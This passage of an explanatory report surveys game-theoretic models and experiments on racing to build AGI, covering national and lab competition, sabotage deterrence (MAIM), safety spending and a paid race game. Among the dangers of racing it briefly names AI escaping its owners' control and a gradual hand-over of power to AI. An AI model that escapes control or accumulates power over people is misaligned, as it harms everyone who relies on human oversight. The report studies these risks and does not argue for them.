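The report by Abraham and colleagues uses almost the same mathematics as the essay, though its title seems to contradict the essay. Its model has two countries, each of which develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger.

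The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the danger cost c, and a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a Stag Hunt when it is less. Fear is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and greed is fear minus c. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20%, fear is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If c is 1, greed is 0.8, so both countries accelerate. If c is 3, greed is −1.2 and an agreement becomes possible, though fear is still 1.8.

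The RAND researchers expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is a judgement about how governments now see A, B and c. It doesn't follow from the model, because the researchers don't estimate any of those numbers. Their model also shares the essay's most important assumption, that the full cost c is incurred as soon as one country accelerates, so the second adds no danger. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

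They then let the countries choose again and again. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. This matters for a race to automate research, which consists of many decisions about models, chips and staff. Suppose each country keeps to one policy until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable if

(chance AGI arrives this round ÷ chance it doesn't) × greed < C − F

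where C is what a country earns each round if both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone.

A greedy race becomes harder to stop as AGI gets closer. With greed at 0.8 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, holding back needs to yield only about 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs to yield 0.8 more.

But the same formula gives the opposite result when the danger is high enough to make greed negative. With greed at −1.2 and a 10% chance of AGI, restraint is stable only if accelerating alone earns less than about 0.13 extra per round. At a 50% chance, that limit rises to 1.2. This case may describe the labs better, since a company that releases early usually earns more in the meantime. Those earnings can outweigh a serious fear of the technology while AGI seems distant, but they matter less relative to the catastrophe when AGI seems close.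 Automating AI research could therefore push companies towards caution if their leaders already believe the danger outweighs the prize.

Repetition also makes punishment possible. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this strategy can keep both countries holding back, as long as both do better by holding back together than by accelerating together. It works only if each can detect the other's cheating, so a secret speed-up inside a lab would be hard to punish.

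### Reasons to think greed is smaller than it looks

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion by argument instead of algebra. They start with the racers' own view of the payoffs and change one number at a time. They caution readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
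| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They lower P because a race brings several separate dangers. AI might escape control, or its owner might use it to dominate everyone else. A rival might start a war to prevent that domination. Rapid disruption might break down the systems a society depends on, or competition might push people to gradually hand power to AI. Making AI do what its owner wants would remove only the danger of AI with its own goals. The essay's p covers only loss of control by the winner, so the overall chance of catastrophe would be higher than p if the other dangers are real.

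A race also weakens safety research. Much of that research aims to find out when a model is too dangerous to train further or release, and a lab that can't stop can do little with such a finding. If a race doubled the speed of development, each generation of models would be at the frontier for half as long, so researchers would have less time to study it or use it for safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T because the winner may not get to dominate anyone. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and rivals can stay close, for example by stealing a model. They report that experts generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. An intelligence explosion could open a bigger gap, but they argue that it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control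 were lost, no country would hold the advantage.

Even in the last row, where greed is zero, a country loses nothing by racing. It does equally well by racing or pausing if its rival pauses, and better by racing if its rival races. Pausing is the better choice for a country that trusts its rival only if greed falls below zero. That could happen if human extinction is much worse than defeat, a possibility the paper mentions in a footnote but then sets aside.

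Their other argument is stronger, and simple models leave it out. If a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, the country can't treat the rival's choice as fixed. Under the essay's payoffs, with a 15% risk of catastrophe and a 40% chance that the rival pauses if the country races, racing is worth about −1.0 on average. If the rival's chance of pausing stayed at 40% when the country paused, pausing would be worth −1.3, so the country should race. But if pausing raised that chance to 55%, pausing would be slightly better.

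Whether restraint has that effect on a rival is an empirical question. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it often would, because they did not believe a race to AGI had started. They thought a country that started one might make an enemy of the rival it feared. They took no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

### Greedy states and insecure ones

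In the models so far, both sides want to win equally. In international relations, Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. A purely insecure state would gain nothing from dominating anyone but is afraid of being dominated. Suppose that such a state values winning at 0, losing at −1 and catastrophe still at −9. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, its greed is −0.45 and its fear is about 0.48, so it will pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 51% likely to pause. Two such states face a Stag Hunt however small the risk of catastrophe, because neither has any reason to race if the other has paused.

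Suppose an insecure state can't tell whether its rival is also insecure or is greedy. At a 5% risk, a greedy state with the essay's payoffs will always race. If the insecure state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is greedy, it will race too, and the rival may take that as proof that the insecure state is greedy. Robert Jervis analysed this problem, the *security dilemma*, in 1978. As Abraham and colleagues explain, countries that try to make themselves safer often threaten others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. That distinction is hard to make in automated AI research, since the same agents could produce better cyber defences or better cyberattacks.

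Threats can backfire against an insecure rival, and reassurance would only help a greedy one. A government that is unsure which it faces could look at whether its rival accepts limits that would set back a greedy state more than an insecure one, such as inspections of the rival's largest computing centres.

### Sabotage

A country that fears losing the race can try to stop its rival instead of racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat to keep the race stable through deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, physically attacking its data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try.

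Sabotage can weaken both greed and fear. With the essay's payoffs at a 5% risk, greed is 0.50 and both sides race. If sabotage would stop a lone racer four times out of five, the racer's expected gain falls to 0.10, and racing isn't worthwhile if the expected losses from a wasted project or retaliation exceed that. For the country that pauses, relying on sabotage has an expected payoff of −0.28, better than the −0.45 from joining the race, so it no longer needs to race out of fear. This assumes that carrying out the attack does the country no harm. If the risk of war lowers its expected payoff by more than 0.17, the country would do better to race.

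In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China. He finds that both would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet in a single round the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition could help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Root finds a possible way out only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Fear of those risks could again give both countries a reason to cooperate.

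Critics of MAIM doubt that states would or could carry out the threat. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, since sabotage could allow more time for safety work, but they expect sabotage to become less effective. Better algorithms would eventually let a country make progress without huge data centres that an enemy can target. AI might also find and fix the security flaws that covert attacks depend on, which would leave missiles as the main threat. They add that a state preparing for this contest would want AI that is good at gaining power over an adversary, and such AI could be more dangerous to everyone.

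IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the original proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries should advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the arrangement too dangerous to encourage. But the recommendation loses its basis if the prediction is wrong, either because China couldn't do enough damage or because the United States wouldn't back down.

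The threat also depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre where it wrongly believes its opponent is training a leading model. The state might make this mistake because its opponent has begun to hide its work. A state could start a war this way even if it only wanted to avoid defeat.

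## Models of many competing laboratories

A real lab has several competitors, and it chooses how fast to go and how much computing power to put into safety, not just whether to race or pause. Since 2013, researchers have built models that include some of these features. In most of them, adding competitors makes everyone less careful. Their results conflict on whether one lab's restraint spreads to the others and whether competitors are safer when they can see each other's progress.

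### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The paper was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

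A team receives 1 for building a safe AI, 1 − e if another team builds one first, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

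s = μ/(en)

Teams take full precautions if μ/(en) is more than 1, where μ is how much skill matters, e is the level of enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more safety, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
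|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. Knowing about capability also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

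Enmity in this model combines greed with fear of rivals. It measures how much a team prefers winning to having a rival win. A team will skip the same precautions whether it sees that difference as a prize or as a loss. Some team always builds the AI, so a team that fears the technology can only be more careful with its own version.

### How much luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If kᵢ is a state's capability minus its safety level, and kⱼ is its rival's, then

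chance that i wins = exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. Armstrong's warning about information therefore applies mostly to such races.

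They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and a matter of luck when researchers must search widely for something that works. Agents that mainly refine today's methods would probably make the AI race more decisive, while agents that look for new methods might make it less decisive.

In an extension, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous because safety becomes a public good. Each state bears the burden of its own precautions, but everyone benefits from them. In the two-player race, a second source of danger could be a reason to pause alone, because pausing removed that danger. In this model, states choose only how careful to be, and each leaves more of the precautions to the other.

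### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in "doom".

In the model, firms race even when the market exceeds a critical size, above which the expected payoff of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, it may as well take part and hope to win.

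An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, doom is worth −20 to every firm, and AGI has a 50% chance of ending in doom whoever builds it. The firm that builds it can expect −5, so no firm would build it if the others stayed out. But a firm that stays out while others race can expect −10. Joining the race is therefore better, as long as it doesn't raise the chance of doom.

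Such a firm might be very afraid of the technology and still race if it believes that it can't reduce the danger by staying out. Its position is much like a hunter's in the Stag Hunt, except that it doesn't need to fear what a rival would do with AGI.

These firms would have a selfish reason to want a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the labs' own calls for regulation need not come from public spirit, since a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. A lab could sincerely support such a rule while spending billions on the race.

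If every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, extra resources can make a market with few firms safer, because the firms have enough for both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make such a market more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

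Firms can also be cautious for greedy reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to let its rivals run the risky experiments and learn from the results. An outsider could easily mistake that delay for fear of the technology.

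### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race to automate research. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

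The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the most important ones from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that labs racing at full speed put half of it into capability research.

Each lab tries to maximize

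exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

H is the danger that builds up at all three labs during the takeoff period, so exp(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the month when the lab finishes, and r is its monthly discount rate, 0.25%. B is what a surviving lab is worth without commercial leadership, Π is the value of that leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

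Slowing down gives safety research more time, so another month of delay usually removes some danger. A lab accepts the month only if it removes enough danger, and Gan calls the minimum the lab's "hurdle". The hurdle is higher because the labs compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest. In the table, N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half), and κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 a month). The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

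| | Hurdle | Danger a month of delay must remove | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | r + κ(N − 1)π/N | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but the prize doesn't depend on speed | Nr | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
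| Common rule | r | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximize the labs' combined payoff, which excludes gains and losses to customers and the public. Even so, labs that cared only about their own value would almost stop capability research if they could bind each other to this rule.

How much of the race Gan attributes to the prize depends on which of two forces is removed first, the contest for the prize or each lab's failure to count all the danger it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, since a lab that counts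 a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

The contest is the closest thing in this model to greed, though a lab may also speed up for fear of losing the prize. The assumed discount rate and shared danger could not explain why labs would race at 50%, so Gan set the strength of the contest to make up the difference. Gan did not find from data that the contest drives real labs.

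The result is weaker if the technology is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20% when Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. If that chance is below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger alone would push labs beyond the assumed speed, so the method no longer works. Gan notes that median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10%, though those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

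If safety knowledge did not accumulate during a delay, waiting would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout, an increase of almost 3,000 times. Investors might not pay for that much computing power while the labs did hardly any capability research. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

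Gan also tests takeoff periods of different lengths while keeping the strength of the contest fixed. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, labs put 33% of their computing power into capability research. If it lasts a year or less, they put in 95%, the most available after safety's share. Each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous in a short takeoff, so a lab avoids more danger by hurrying through. If automation compresses AI progress into fewer months, it could therefore make labs race harder without changing what they want.

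### Whether one lab's restraint spreads

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can slow its rivals if it credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously. Its rivals then face less pressure and slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

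The response is weaker in Gan's model. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder limit of 10% on one lab lowers the risk to 68%.

Small acts of restraint may even make rivals speed up. When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win. A lab that already expects to win a large prize has more to lose in a catastrophe, and extra speed adds proportionately less to what it expects to have. But it also faces a closer contest with the labs that remain. Gan finds that rivals slow down if

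Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times a lab's other stake, and with four, more than eight times. The baseline prize is exactly three times the other stake, so a very small step back by one lab has no effect on its rivals.

The number of labs also affects how hard they race. With the prize and other stakes unchanged, two labs each put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%. The risk rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These results assume that extra labs don't add to the industry's total danger when every lab chooses the same research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors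 reach a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide one pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's labs has its own.

### Enough danger to slow down

Firms might slow down without a rule or a promise if they thought a disaster would end their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time. "Pacing" means advancing with the threshold.

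A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth what it actually is. They find three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either can do better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does.
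- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they can settle into pacing, but all-out racing is no longer stable.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But a firm that starts slightly ahead gets 0.340 if it slows while its rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races at once. It would prefer that both slow down, but it won't slow down first.

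The range in which this can happen is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm each firm does to the other by advancing. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, a larger β lowers the bottom of the range and leaves the top unchanged. Pacing then becomes possible at lower levels of danger, because firms that hurt each other more gain less from racing together. In this model, fear of rivals can trap firms in a race they would both like to leave, but it doesn't make caution impossible.

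These firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so even greedy firms can be cautious if they expect to earn money for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing. If the firms also cared about harm to the public, they would pace more readily.

Pacing hurts the leader, which must wait while its rival catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader won't wait and races forever. A late alarm could therefore have less effect than the same alarm given earlier, even if everyone believed it.

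*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states that may deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology until it catches up. A follower that is very hostile and fairly close behind gambles on getting ahead by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, and a leader that widens its lead could make its rival more reckless.

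### Secret progress and open publication

Fudenberg and Koh also add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that a firm's rivals learn about a model only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up for L units of time builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. The delay's length makes no difference at lower levels, where they can't sustain pacing, or at higher levels, where they can.

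The firms can tolerate longer secrecy as the danger grows. With the profit figures above, they can keep pacing despite a delay about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Placing outside evaluators in a lab would shorten the delay if they could report what they found, which METR could do only partly at Anthropic.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge made the race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose once, so they can only use information to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. A firm has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival would soon find out, so information is more useful when the labs have a limit to enforce.

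Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All three would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Both reasons for excessive speed would disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule.

Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything, and real publication would fall short of that. A lab that published late would keep a head start, and any research it kept private would give it a reason to speed up. Gan also leaves out the possibility that foreign labs could use the findings. Anthropic worries that details of its acceleration would give others a roadmap. That worry is reasonable for a single disclosure, since helping rivals catch up doesn't remove their reason to race.

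### When better safety brings more risk

Safety research can lead competitors to use technology they had been avoiding, an effect known as risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even raise the total risk. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so neither of two competitors uses it. If researchers cut that chance to 10% and both competitors then deploy the system, the total risk rises from zero to at least 10%.

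In Gan's model, safety work still helps, but racing cancels part of the benefit. If every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1% at the same safety share.

Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect on speed. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within the threshold gives up less growth when the threshold rises quickly. But in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, the danger keeps states from using the technology, and safety research removes that obstacle. Safety research is therefore more likely to slow a race if labs have already agreed to let it set their pace.

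Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Making the audits compulsory wouldn't change that. The accord could still lower the risk by improving safety work, although if it made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster and cancel 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An auditor with the power to hold back an AI model could slow a lab directly, but the accord sets no penalties.

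### Conditions that raise or lower caution

| Condition | Caution | Model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competitors | Usually falls | Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster |
| More competitors | Falls | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms share a fixed pool of resources |
| More competitors | Falls | Gan | Extra labs don't raise total danger at a given research share |
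| More enmity | Falls | Armstrong and colleagues | Somebody will build the AI |
| Small leads settle the race | Usually falls | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Precautions reduce performance |
| Capabilities become public | Usually falls | Armstrong and colleagues | The best score always wins |
| Capabilities go from private to public | Rises, unless the race is very decisive | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck affects who wins |
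| Rivals see secret progress sooner | Rises at middling danger | Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can speed up in response |
| Greater danger from racing | Rises | Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms know the danger, and safety isn't too far behind |
| One firm credibly commits to slow down | Rises among rivals | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals believe the commitment |
| One lab slows down slightly | Rises or falls among rivals | Gan | The prize is large or small for the number of labs |
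| Common rule on research | Rises greatly | Gan | Safety knowledge grows during the delay |
| Every lab publishes its findings at once | Rises to the common-rule level | Gan | No private research or foreign rivals |
| Shorter takeoff period | Falls | Gan | A head start is worth as much as before |
| Faster safety progress | Rises | Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can let safety set their pace |
| Researchers make a risky technology safer | Can fall | *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Danger had kept competitors from deploying it |
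| Safety audits without a speed limit | Speed doesn't fall | Gan | Auditors can't delay a model |

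## Experiments and simulated crises

The formal models assume that labs and governments work out what is best for them and then do it, but people may not behave that way. Researchers have studied actual behaviour by paying members of the public to play a simple race game and by asking officials and experts to act out an AI crisis. The paid players hardly responded to a large increase in danger, but they tended to take risks after their rival did. In the simulated crises, players who worried about the technology favoured cooperation, while those who worried about China favoured speed or confrontation.

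### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran a company that competed with the other's for "technological supremacy". The written instructions didn't mention AI.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They could see each other's previous move, earnings and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

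The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize. In each round, they also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned a player more in that round, and it also brought the player closer to the prize.

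At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. Players who had lost faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

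Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

### The danger made little difference

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

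The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. To measure their attitudes to risk, each player had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, though the difference could easily be chance.

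The researchers then added the 10% group, which played Unsafe 64.0% of the time. In simple comparisons, the gap between this group and each of the others was statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) The gap was no longer significant after they controlled for players' backgrounds and accounted for paired players' influence on each other. They also ran the three groups on different dates, so some of the gap might reflect who happened to sign up. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

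The payoffs help explain why the danger mattered so little. The table shows how many points a player could expect to earn over a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The column for a single Unsafe move was added for this report and does not come from the paper.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
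|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, the level of danger should have greatly changed their behaviour. Greed, the gain from always playing Unsafe against a rival who always plays Safe, falls from about 50 points when the maximum risk is 10% to −47 when it is 90%. Fear, the loss from always playing Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe, falls from 56 points to about 1 over the same range. At 90%, Safe would be the better choice for a player who saw more than about a 3% chance that the rival would play Safe.

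But a player could also play Unsafe just once in the nine rounds. That puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, one Unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It raises the player's expected earnings by 50 points in the 10% group and by 40 in the 90% group. Each player could therefore have been tempted to play Unsafe occasionally, however dangerous it was to do so every round.

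This doesn't explain why players went on to choose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, including copying a rival's last move. When these players respond strongly to payoffs, they almost never choose Unsafe at high risk. The model matched the experiment best when its players responded only weakly to payoffs and often switched strategies at random, so a lot of the behaviour in the experiment may have been noise.

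### Reacting to a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the most detailed analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607) for players who had just played Safe themselves. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, they would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. In a simpler analysis that averages over all players, the multiplier was about 2.3.

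The effect looks weaker in the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The multiplier in that analysis is 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure could come from pairs in which both players settled early into playing Unsafe, rather than from players responding to each other's moves.

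The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant when it didn't. In contrast, among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. One reason might be that habitual risk-takers are often ahead because they take risks, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of being behind.

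Other experiments give the idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed research on contests and report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win, when taking risks improves their relative performance, or when the winner takes a larger share of the reward. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the person's current position and whether they won or lost before. Few of those experiments involved a repeated race in which risky choices speed up progress and the danger accumulates. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicted such gambling only from a very hostile follower.

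Even if players do copy each other, their motive is unclear. Someone who answers Unsafe with Unsafe may be afraid of losing or may want the £2. They may also be retaliating, as people often do in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that involve no race. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the copying as an example of that general habit. After the game, they asked players to explain their choices and say whether the rival had affected them. The paper doesn't analyse the answers, which might help separate greed from fear where the moves alone can't.

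### Why the danger was the wrong kind

The experiment's most important limitation is that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Players had reason to worry about their own setbacks, as a company worries that its product will fail, but no reason to fear the technology in a rival's hands.

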